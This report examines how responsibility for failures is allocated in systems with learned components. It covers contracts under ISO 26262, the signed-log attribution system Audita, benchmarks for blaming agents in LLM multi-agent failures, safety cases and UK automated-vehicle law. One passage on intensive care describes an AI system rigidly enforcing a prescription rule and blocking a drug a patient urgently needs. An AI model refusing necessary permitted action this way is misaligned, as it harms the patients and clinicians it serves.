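Contracts between components suit industries where many companies build one product. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) developed its mathematics for designers who work on parts of a system at the same time in different places. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, requires a similar arrangement between companies. A carmaker and a supplier that divide safety work must make a development interface agreement, which specifies who carries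 out each activity, which documents they exchange and whom they contact about safety problems.

Many suppliers develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the car will require, develops the part to meet those requirements and documents its assumptions. The carmaker then has to check them against the actual car. If a carmaker fitted the detector from the braking example to a car that drives itself at 60 km/h, this check should reveal the mismatch, and either the detector or the car would have to change.

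A development interface agreement mostly covers the work to be done, while an assume-guarantee contract specifies how a component must behave. A supplier can complete every activity in the agreement and still deliver a brake that responds too late. After an accident, investigators would use the contract to find the faulty component and the agreement to find out whether anyone had neglected their work. *Apport des méthodes formelles pour l’exploitation de logs informatiques* (Astefanoaei, Gössler and colleagues) describes formal ways to put responsibilities into software contracts, including agreeing beforehand who is responsible for each kind of malfunction.

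ISO 26262 is less helpful for learned components. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, it covers hardware failures and software bugs, but a car in which everything works can still make an unsafe decision. A detector that misses a pedestrian may contain no bug at all.

### Guarantees for learned components

The supplier of a learned detector can't promise that it will find every pedestrian, but may promise that it will find 99.9% of them. One miss doesn't breach this guarantee. A tester can show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it by running about 3,000 trials without a miss, because a detector just below 99.9% would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999ⁿ = 0.05). If the detector misses once, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in all.

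Proving a breach is also difficult. A detector that finds exactly 99.9% of pedestrians will miss three in 3,000 on average, and sometimes more by chance:

| Misses in 3,000 trials | What the test shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The detector meets the guarantee |
| 1 to 6 | Neither compliance nor a breach |
| 7 or more | The detector breaches the guarantee |

The contract should therefore specify whether the carmaker has to prove a breach or the supplier has to prove compliance. If the burden is on the carmaker, it has about a 60% chance of failing to prove a breach even when the detector misses twice as many pedestrians as allowed. If the burden is on the supplier, it has about a 26% chance of failing to prove compliance even when the detector is ten times better than required.

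These figures assume independent trials. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same few people, so each trial should be a separate encounter. A miss rate also doesn't specify how the misses are spread. Paterson and colleagues' requirement for stop signs allows about eight missed frames on each approach. If all eight were consecutive, a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.7 metres without a report of the sign. The planner's supplier therefore also needs a limit on consecutive misses.

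*ScenicProver* (2025) adapts contracts to such components by calculating the probability, across a system's possible runs, that the system satisfies its contract. This is more realistic than a yes-or-no answer, but it counts every run in which the assumptions fail as a success. Suppose the assumptions fail in 400 of 1,000 simulated runs and the detector breaks its guarantee in 30 of the other 600. The detector satisfies the contract in 97% of all runs but keeps its guarantee in only 95% of the runs in which the assumptions hold, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

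Herd and colleagues avoid this problem by writing a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions, and together these form a guarantee for the whole operational design domain. But this can take a lot of data. If each of Paterson and colleagues' 1,728 combinations of conditions needed 3,000 trials, the tester would have to run over five million. Herd and colleagues don't require a fixed number of trials. They update their measure of uncertainty as evidence arrives, so a carmaker can at least see which situations have hardly any evidence.

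*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using contracts mainly as documentation. They would record the conditions in which a learned component should work and the properties its output should have, without guaranteeing either. They should also specify units, coordinate systems, confidence levels and how to handle ambiguous observations, so that a planner doesn't treat an uncertain detection as a fact. Such documentation is weaker than a promise by the supplier and would make a breach harder to establish.

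### When is the data "similar"?

The assumptions of a learned component are often harder to check than its guarantee. Engineers can check an assumption about a car's speed by measuring it, but a detector's guarantee typically assumes that the images it receives are similar to those in its tests. If the detector misses a woman pushing a bicycle, the supplier can say that this assumption failed because the tests contained few such people. If "similar" has no agreed definition, the supplier could make this argument after almost any miss, and the guarantee would be worth very little.

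The parties could agree on a definition before release, for example by having a second program score how unusual each image is. The score would have to go into the log before anyone knew the outcome. But such a program makes mistakes too, and it may accept an image that differs from the test data in exactly the way that causes the detector's errors.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments made by AI agents, raises the same problem for assumptions that remain after everything provable has been proved: which of them the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. For the detector, the supplier could accept responsibility for misses on images that the second program had passed as normal, and the carmaker for cases where the program had raised an alarm in time but the car kept going at the same speed.

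## Records and tests of automated fault attribution

To apply a contract, investigators need to know what each component received and did, and they rely on logs for this. Engineers mostly design logs for debugging. Du and Chen point out that such logs don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. Once compensation depends on the log, every company involved has a reason to dispute it.

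### What the record must contain

An investigator who has only the text of the messages sent to a robot can't always tell which programs caused an accident. Suppose two planning programs from different suppliers each order a warehouse robot to speed up, and it hits a worker. Either order alone is enough to cause the accident. If both orders take effect, both programs are causes. If a lock on the machinery stops one order from taking effect, only the other program is a cause, but the messages are exactly the same.

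Du and Chen designed a system called Audita to record the missing facts:

| What investigators need to know | What Audita records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued a command | The author's digital signature | A supplier can deny having sent it |
| On what basis | Citations of the earlier messages the author acted on | An agent that passed on a mistake looks like its source |
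| In what order | A sealed sequence of messages | A late halt command looks like a timely one |
| Whether it took effect | The effect the author intended and the machines' actual state | A locked-out command looks like a real cause |
| Which version was running | The model's identifier and random seed | Nobody can repeat the run |
| Which required action was missing | A register of duties, with an entry for each one not carried out | A supervisor who did nothing doesn't appear at all |

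The system rejects any command that does not cite a message. The command's author could still cite the wrong message, but only under its own signature and before knowing the outcome.

### How Audita finds causes

Audita works in six steps:

1. Every program, robot controller and human supervisor signs its messages with a secret digital key. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
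2. A recorder seals the messages in batches. It gives each batch a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and links it to the fingerprint of the batch before. The suppliers, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same fingerprints, so none of them can rewrite the log unnoticed.
3. The operator defines the outcome exactly, for example "a robot came within 0.5 metres of a person". Audita follows the citations back from that event to collect the messages that led to it.
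4. Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the order to the locked machinery.
5. It gives each remaining actor a degree of responsibility, based on Halpern's modified definition of a cause. Two commands that were each sufficient get 1/2. An actor receives the highest score of any of its messages, so a supplier can't lower its score by splitting one command into three.
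6. It re-runs the events without the suspected cause, or without both causes if either was sufficient. If the risk of the outcome doesn't fall by a preset margin, Audita doesn't report the cause.

Someone who controls the log can still delete messages, but the fingerprints show that a message is missing and who wrote it. Audita then reports a range instead of a single score. If one of two sufficient commands is missing, the author of the other gets a range from 1/2 to 1, because the surviving evidence can no longer rule out that the remaining command was the only cause.

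### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Audita's verdict follows the law of negligence. It lists each actor's duties, whether the actor breached them, whether the actor caused the outcome and how severe the harm was. In Du and Chen's simulated factory, the severity of a near-collision is the robot's kinetic energy, so a 200 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s would score 225 joules. An actor is culpable only if it both breached a duty and has a causal score above zero. These actors come from different simulated accidents:

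| Actor | Breach | Causal score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who never sent a required halt | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Planner whose permitted command kept the robot moving | No | 1 | Involved but not culpable |
| Planner who skipped a required review, but whose command had no effect | Yes | 0 | In breach but not a cause |
| Dispatcher who passed on a bad command unchanged | No | 1 | Involved, and marked as a relay |

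Du and Chen intend the verdict to be evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not to divide liability. The verdict includes no separate test for whether the harm was within the scope of the duty, which Porter and colleagues count as an element of negligence.

A program must be able to check whether a party met each duty using only that party's messages and the messages it acted on. Colluding parties can make an innocent party look causally involved, but Audita classifies a party as culpable only if that party's own signed messages breached a duty.

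The same rule excuses errors that breach no duty, such as when a pedestrian detector follows every registered duty but still misses someone. Its supplier may have trained it carelessly, but the log doesn't cover that because it happened before the log began. Du and Chen prove that where rule-following actors can make harmful mistakes, no test confined to the record can both clear every actor that followed its duties and catch every actor whose wrong output caused harm.

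The register of duties matters as much as the causal analysis. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causal facts, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes the register for its own factory could leave out the duties it is most likely to breach, so the insurer and the suppliers should agree to the register beforehand.

### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees depend on re-running the components exactly, with the same model, settings and random seeds. Replays must even run one at a time, because simultaneous replays can change how the computer rounds numbers. If a component runs on a supplier's servers and its output varies, Audita can only repeat the events many times and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. By Du and Chen's formula, 100 runs of each kind are enough for 95% confidence only if removing the cause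 lowers the measured risk by at least 30 percentage points more than the preset margin. Reaching the same confidence when it exceeds the margin by only 10 points takes nearly 900 runs of each kind. A physical accident can be re-run only in a simulator, so the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the robots, the floor and the people.

Audita also assumes that actors influence each other only through recorded messages. A phone call from a manager, or a robot that blocks another's path, can affect events without leaving a message. Du and Chen tested the effect of such gaps by leaving 31% of the coordination unrecorded. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but in 1,200 simulated cases it never assigned any actor too much. A finding that an actor was not responsible therefore applies only to the recorded evidence.

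The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. Audita can tolerate dishonest key holders because it still attributes their messages to them correctly. But a thief could sign a reckless command in someone else's name, and the victim would then be blamed for the breach and given the causal score. This is the most damaging failure for an innocent party, because the signatures that normally protect it would include a forged one that incriminates it.

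### Tests on simulated failures

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI agents solving school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. They planted faults, basing the mix on a published survey of how such teams fail, and produced three sets of 480 runs. In 138 of the 145 failures they analysed, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator could have prevented the failure by doing its duty.

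They measured each method's error by adding up the differences between the responsibility scores it gave and the correct ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model names the culprit | 0.589 |
| Remove one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but no answers | 0.159 |

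Audita's error is roughly a third of the language model's, but the comparison is biased towards Audita. The correct scores come from the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita applies, and a judge that names one responsible agent can't describe a failure with two. The judge was also a fairly old model, Qwen2.5-72B. The Shapley value is a fairer comparison because it can divide responsibility among agents, and it did better than a version of Audita that ignored duties. Most of Audita's advantage therefore comes from its information about what each agent was supposed to do. When a much smaller model ran the agents, the Shapley value had a lower error than even the full version of Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

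For physical accidents, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a factory with several robots. They based it on 42 public records of real robot accidents, mostly from American safety agencies. Of these, 11 involved a single bad command, 11 a missing safeguard and 7 a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance. The rest involved defeated protections, combinations of failures and, in one case, a bad instruction passed down a chain. The average errors over 300 simulated versions of each type were:

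| Type of incident | Audita | Language model | Remove one command at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, either one sufficient | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| The same messages, but one command had no effect | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A dangerous command stopped in time, then another causes harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A required halt never sent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
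| A bad order passed down a chain | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Audita's perfect scores show that the software applies its definitions correctly. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same definitions, using separate code, so the comparison doesn't test whether those definitions match what an accident investigator or a court would conclude. The incidents with two sufficient commands, where the other methods do worst, also come from legal theory, and none of the 42 real accidents had that structure.

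In 300 incidents that were nobody's fault, the language-model judges named a culprit every time, although the instructions offered "none" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a worker was struck during maintenance because a supervisor hadn't sent a halt command. Unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a candidate, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on the format. Audita made neither mistake, because it could identify the missing halt command from its register of duties.

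Each incident needs only about 118 kilobytes of storage, but the calculation time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. It takes about a second with 8 possible causes and 62 seconds with 14, so 20 would take over an hour.

### Asking a language model who is to blame

In most research on automated attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task and reported that the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 184 logs, and human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds.

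Newer methods do better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shows the model full details only of the steps linked to the final result, with a short overview of the rest. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and is responsible for the mistake even though others repeat it.

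These are among the best results of 2026:

| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 184, with the correct answer to the task | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| All 184, with the correct answer to the task | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| All 184, without the correct answer | BLADE | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| 28 of the longer logs | Claude Opus 5, simply asked | 82.1% | 35.7% |
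| 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, without the correct answer | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The result for Claude Opus 5 comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The model was correct in 23 of 28 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 64% and 92%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that investigators of real failures often lack the correct answer, so the results obtained without it are more realistic.

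Step accuracy has more than tripled since 2025, but the best methods still choose the wrong step more than half the time. Some errors may come from the labels. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent during the decisive error, and the label omits it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 logs that allows more than one expert view of the same failure.

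A method can also score well without identifying what caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because in most failures the agent gave up, and the labels put such failures at the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that a replay could confirm, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A benchmark should therefore report how much better a method does than such a rule.

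Audita loses its advantage on the Who&When logs. Nobody can re-run the logged events, and the messages have no signatures, so Du and Chen could test only a reduced version that reads the text. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about as well as the same language model did without Audita. Access to a working copy of the system can help a language model too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests judged whether the agent or the task itself was at fault in failed software projects. Its agreement with human experts was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between the experts. Other models benefited less from this access.

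### Planted faults and real accidents

Researchers often plant faults so that they know the right answer. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so a causal test supports each label.

Planted faults seem much easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues tested their method on both kinds of failure in Magentic-One, a team of agents that carries out web and file tasks. The method found the right step in 80.9% of runs with planted faults but only 31.0% of runs with natural ones. This may partly be because many of the planted runs were short, but the method was still right in 56.1% of planted runs with more than seven agent steps. A planted error may stand out because it doesn't fit the successful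 run around it, whereas a natural failure can develop from several small misunderstandings.

Planting a fault can also accidentally give away its location. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with planted faults, Guo and colleagues noticed that the altered step was the only one that didn't match the coordinating agent's notes. They removed the notes before testing. Otherwise, a method could have scored 78% just by comparing the steps with the notes.

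*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris. Its monitoring software detected the faults that researchers injected, but tests on hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

Audita has not yet been tested against independent investigations of real accidents. Its maths failures include planted faults, and all of the CulpaBench incidents are simulated. The 42 accident reports can't be used for such a test because they describe events in prose and contain no signed commands to analyse. Factories would have to install the recorder and register the duties before an accident happened, and independent investigators would have to reach their conclusions without seeing Audita's.

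## Responsibility claims in the safety case

Audita can detect a missing halt command only if, before the accident, somebody registered the duty to send it. Many developers already write a safety case, where they could record such duties. Ryan and colleagues propose adding role diagrams to it as evidence, alongside the fault trees and hazard logs that show how engineers looked for technical failures.

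A role diagram is only evidence, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, calls for an argument showing what each document contributes to safety. The diagram alone contributes fairly little, because the person it names may not know about the job or have time for it.

### A small responsibility argument

Suppose a company runs 40 driverless taxis with the emergency braking system from the contracts example. Those contracts assume a clean camera lens and sound tyres, so somebody has to clean the lenses and check the tyres. The company's safety case claims that its taxis brake in time for pedestrians. The company could support this with an argument whose top claim is that every task that reduces risk has a capable, informed owner.

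| Supporting claim | What it means for lens cleaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the tasks | Lens cleaning is on the list | Assumptions in the contracts, guideword table |
| Each task has a named owner | The night cleaner at the depot has the job | Role diagram |
| The owner has accepted the task | The cleaning firm has agreed to do it | Supplier agreement |
| The owner knows how to do it and why it matters | The cleaner knows that a dirty lens can hide a pedestrian | Training record |
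| The owner has enough time, tools and authority | The cleaner can finish every car, and can keep a dirty one off the road | Staff rota, written authority, observation of a shift |

The claim about finding the tasks applies once to the whole list, and the other four apply to each task. With 12 tasks, the company would have 49 claims to support. That is a lot of work for one hazard, so a company would probably do it in full only for the most important tasks.

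This argument could fail in winter. Suppose a lens takes ten minutes to clean, so one cleaner needs 400 minutes of an eight-hour shift to do all 40 cars. If the council salts the roads and each lens needs cleaning twice a night, the cleaner has 80 cleanings to do and time for only 48. The role diagram, supplier agreement and training record would still be accurate, but the top claim would be false. The rota would reveal the problem only if someone compared it with the winter workload, which the guideword "overloaded" should prompt a team to do.

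Written evidence can also differ from what people do, as it did for the nurses who updated the hospital's bed database late. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from intensive care. Under the standard procedure, a nurse needs a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell her to give it before the prescription is written. Her training record would show that she knows the rule, but an AI system designed around the rule could block the drug just when the patient needs it. The table therefore includes observation of a shift.

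### Where the York methods have room for it

The BIG Argument (the letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for a whole safety case for an AI system. It combines four arguments, and none of them is about responsibility, although each touches on it:

| Argument | Main claim | Closest it comes to responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (PRAISE) | Using the system is ethically acceptable | People must be able to step in, and records must show why developers made their decisions |
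| Whole system (SACE) | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life | A note on separating human and system responsibilities |
| Model with a specific purpose (AMLAS) | The model meets the safety requirements allocated to it | A trace from each hazard to the training data and tests |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Oversight as one possible control |

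The ethics argument uses a pattern called PRAISE, which Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) published in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Under PRAISE, the use of a system is ethically acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Developers support this claim by arguing that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and respects human autonomy, and that the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. Porter and colleagues deliberately leave out responsibility because they consider it a complex goal with its own methods, particularly in law. They expect that a separate responsibility argument will eventually connect to theirs.

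Whoever writes that argument could use parts of PRAISE, such as its claim that people can physically stop or avoid the system. This requires enough time, knowledge and skill, as well as controls within reach. In their driverless taxi example, Porter and colleagues suggest that the car should stop safely before handing over control, so that its passengers don't become moral crumple zones.

Under PRAISE, developers also list who benefits from a system and who bears which risks. PRAISE rules out any system that leaves a group with only risks. The list for the taxi includes legal risks to the companies that develop and run it. If analysts added the legal risks to an individual remote operator, they might find a liability sink. But the operator earns a wage, so she does not bear only risk, and the analysts would have to judge whether her wage is fair compensation for the chance of being prosecuted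 for someone else's mistake.

Version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes SACE, the method for whole systems. It explains in detail how to divide safety requirements among a system's components, but says much less about dividing tasks between people and machines. If a human shares a task with the system, for example by monitoring it, developers should clearly define "the separation of responsibilities". This advice is in a note, which SACE uses only for clarification, and not in a required step, which would contain the word "shall".

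One of SACE's examples shows what a responsibility argument could add. If an automatic insulin pump in a hospital loses its connection to the patient's records, it may be unable to change the dose until the connection returns or a healthcare professional takes action. This limit is sensible, but it leaves a task to an unspecified professional. A responsibility argument would have to establish which professional has the task and how they would find out about the lost connection, including at night.

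SACE leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. It also covers only the work that developers do before deployment. A taxi company could use SACE to show that its cars are safe with clean lenses, but cleaning the lenses each night would come under operational safety management, which SACE does not cover.

For learned components with a specific purpose, the BIG Argument uses the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages cover, in order, the component's role in safety, requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, but none is devoted to who does the work.

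Habli and colleagues connect this technical work with accountability. They recommend tracing each risk of harm to the requirements, data and tests meant to reduce it. In their example, a learned program recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose can cause serious harm. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers then changed the training procedure to penalize sudden dose changes, and the figure fell to 8%.

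An investigator could use this trace to find out what the developers changed and why, but not who had the authority to decide whether 8% was good enough when clinicians managed 3%. Accountability requires both a trace between technical claims and a record of who accepted the remaining risk.

A safety case for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, argues either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that controls keep the risk down. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), interest in safety cases for the most advanced models has grown considerably since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Habli and colleagues mention oversight by a credible AI adviser as one control. If AI systems can have tasks but no duties, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* assumes, the safety case would still have to name the people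 who decided to trust the adviser.

Some newer proposals make authority an explicit part of the safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the top claim identify the system's authority structure along with its software versions and operating conditions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that safety arguments for AI agents track delegated authority. Authority matters here because nobody can properly be responsible for stopping a system if they aren't allowed to stop it.

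### Named owners in standards

The NHS standards for England are unusually specific about who must approve a safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Under the 2018 versions, each side must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management, who approves that side's safety case. For a program like the diabetes predictor, the officer at the organisation using it would be the obvious person for the manufacturer's officer to tell about patients for whom the predictions are less reliable.

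A Clinical Safety Officer oversees the safety work but does not do all of it, so the appointment supports only a small part of the argument in the table. An officer who approves a case based on test results she cannot check could also become a liability sink for the developers, taking the blame and putting her professional registration at risk.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but does not set a pass mark for safety. These vehicles have no driver to notice a worn tyre or an unfastened seat belt, so the developers have to find another way to cover such jobs. The independent assessor checks whether the safety case is adequate, but the company remains responsible for the risks.

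The main rules for AI in British defence are in JSP 936, and the Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. The rules put into practice earlier ethical principles, including the principle that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established. Defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee this. These officers have the authority to delay a project but are far from the daily work. A safety case that names only the senior officer would leave most of the system's tasks without an owner.

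English law on tall residential buildings offers a useful comparison. Habli and colleagues describe construction as the latest industry to adopt safety cases, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, each such building has a principal accountable person, which can be a company. That person must prepare the safety case report, and so cannot claim that the job belonged to somebody else.

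### Reducing risk and showing diligence

Ryan and colleagues expect safety cases to reduce risk and to protect diligent people, but that protection depends on the kind of legal claim. Where liability requires fault, evidence of diligence can be a defence. British health and safety law uses a similar standard when it requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need to prove fault, so evidence of diligence helps the defendant much less.

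The two purposes sometimes call for different evidence. The taxi company could keep a record of the cleaner's training, or it could measure how clear each lens is before the car leaves the depot. The training record shows that the company took a reasonable step, but it would look the same if every lens were filthy. The measurements would reveal the salt building up early enough for someone to hire a second cleaner. They would also be stronger evidence of diligence if the company acted on them.

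If the company ignored the measurements for a month and then a taxi hit someone, those measurements would be the most damaging documents in the legal case. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer the training record. A safety case can serve both purposes if the company is willing to look for bad news and respond to it, but a company that mainly wants protection has a reason to collect evidence that can't be used against it.

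### The paper defence

Critics fear that safety cases become paperwork that protects the people who write them without making anyone safer. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed it was safe anyway. The independent adviser who was meant to check their work supported the case without reading the contractor's reports.

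The Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer and an independent checker, so it would have looked sound in a role diagram. A claim that "each task has a named owner" would have been true of the checking, even though the owner was not carrying it out.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the established criticisms of safety cases. An analyst who sets out to show that every task has an owner will probably find a name for each. The supporting documents may also not be independent. If the same manager wrote the rota, signed the supplier agreement and filed the training record, one misunderstanding could make all three wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

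Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is valuable mainly for the way of thinking behind it, and that it becomes bureaucracy when organisations adopt the document without the mindset. This is plausible but hard to test, because anyone can blame a failed safety case on the wrong mindset. They also acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. A more practical reply is to pay an assessor to look for flaws in the argument. An assessor who spent a January night at the depot with a stopwatch would have found the problem with the lenses.

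### Liability and candour

Naming owners may also undermine a just culture by discouraging staff from reporting mistakes. If the cleaner's name is beside "clean every lens" in a document that a court may read, she has a reason not to report that she cleaned the lenses on only half the cars.

Ryan and colleagues try to soften this with answerability. The cleaner is the right person to ask about the dirty lenses, and "I had time for 48" is a complete justification. Her answer also directs attention to whoever wrote the rota. But she has to trust her employer and the courts to distinguish being asked from being blamed, and she has little reason to after the Tempe crash, where only the safety driver faced criminal punishment.

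Another remedy is to state who has each task in the safety case but keep reports of mistakes separately, under legal protection. England protects such reports for serious incidents in healthcare, where the Health Services Safety Investigations Body may not normally disclose what people tell its investigators. Parliament evidently thought that fear of disclosure keeps people quiet, although the rule isn't evidence of how much they would otherwise withhold. The rule also doesn't protect the safety case itself or an ordinary report to a supervisor.

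Fear of liability is only one reason people stay silent. Ryan and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's analysis of the Tempe crash, which found that Uber discouraged staff from speaking about safety concerns. The test programme was under pressure to deliver because people feared for its existence. Keeping names out of the safety case would not have removed that pressure. Habli and colleagues add that people who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system are less able to oversee it, so candour affects safety during normal operation as well as after an accident.

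Someone must also be responsible for maintaining a just culture. Ryan and colleagues assign this duty to Uber as a whole in their diagram of the Tempe crash, partly because the accident report named no individual and partly because they consider the duty collective. That is reasonable as a moral judgement, but it would not meet the taxi company's requirement for a named owner. The company could meet that requirement by giving a particular executive a more specific task, such as answering every safety report within a week.

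### Owned but unsafe

Even if every task has a capable owner who carries it out, the taxis may still be dangerous. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a taxi doing 50 km/h, the taxi will reach her almost before it starts to brake, even if its camera lens is clean. The engineers have to use hazard analysis to find the remedy, which is a lower speed or a different street. A responsibility argument can therefore support the main safety argument but can't replace it.

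The argument is much better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. A task without an owner is a problem, but finding an owner for all 12 tasks doesn't show that the list is complete. SACE has a similar difficulty with hazardous scenarios, and it requires a separate argument for why developers should have confidence in their list. The task list needs the same kind of argument, including a record of who drew it up and which operating staff reviewed it.

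A responsibility argument can also make a worse design look as good as a better one. The taxi company could rely on the night cleaner, or it could fit washers to the cameras and make a car pull over when its view is blocked. The washers would need maintenance, so both designs would have tasks with owners, and both could satisfy the top claim. But the second design would keep working on a salty road at midday, when the cleaner is at home. The ISO/IEC ranking of protective measures puts safer design first, so the company should try to remove a task before it looks for someone to own it.

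## Laws and verdicts that allocate responsibility

A company that writes a safety case chooses who is responsible for each task, but legislatures and courts can make a party responsible without its agreement. Britain's law on self-driving cars will require a responsible company to be named before a car drives itself on the road. EU law assigns duties along the supply chain. In Florida, a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash six years after it happened.

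### Naming a party in advance

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally a company, with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass a legal test of self-driving. The entity must be reputable, competent and financially sound, and is named in a public register. To pass the test, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to intervene, so a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision can't pass.

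If a vehicle can travel empty or with only passengers, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems along the way. Its duties could overlap with those of the self-driving entity. For example, if salt builds up on a driverless taxi's camera, the operator is responsible for detecting the problem, but the car may also no longer pass the test, which is the self-driving entity's responsibility. Regulations under the Act will have to separate the two sets of duties.

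Other vehicles will drive themselves only part of the time, with a "user-in-charge" on board who could take control but isn't doing so. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives. Suppose a woman's car is authorised to drive itself on motorways. When it approaches roadworks it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which requires her to take control within a set time. The Act requires rules that make this time long enough for her to prepare and take over, but it doesn't specify the length. In this example, she has 30 seconds.

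| Moment | What the car must do | Can she be prosecuted for the way the car is driven? |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Drive safely and legally | No |
| The 30 seconds after the demand | Continue to drive safely and legally | No |
| She takes over after 12 seconds | Obey her | Yes, but not for the result of something the car did earlier, if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would |
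| The 30 seconds end and she hasn't taken over | Alert her again and deal safely with the situation | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal with it safely |

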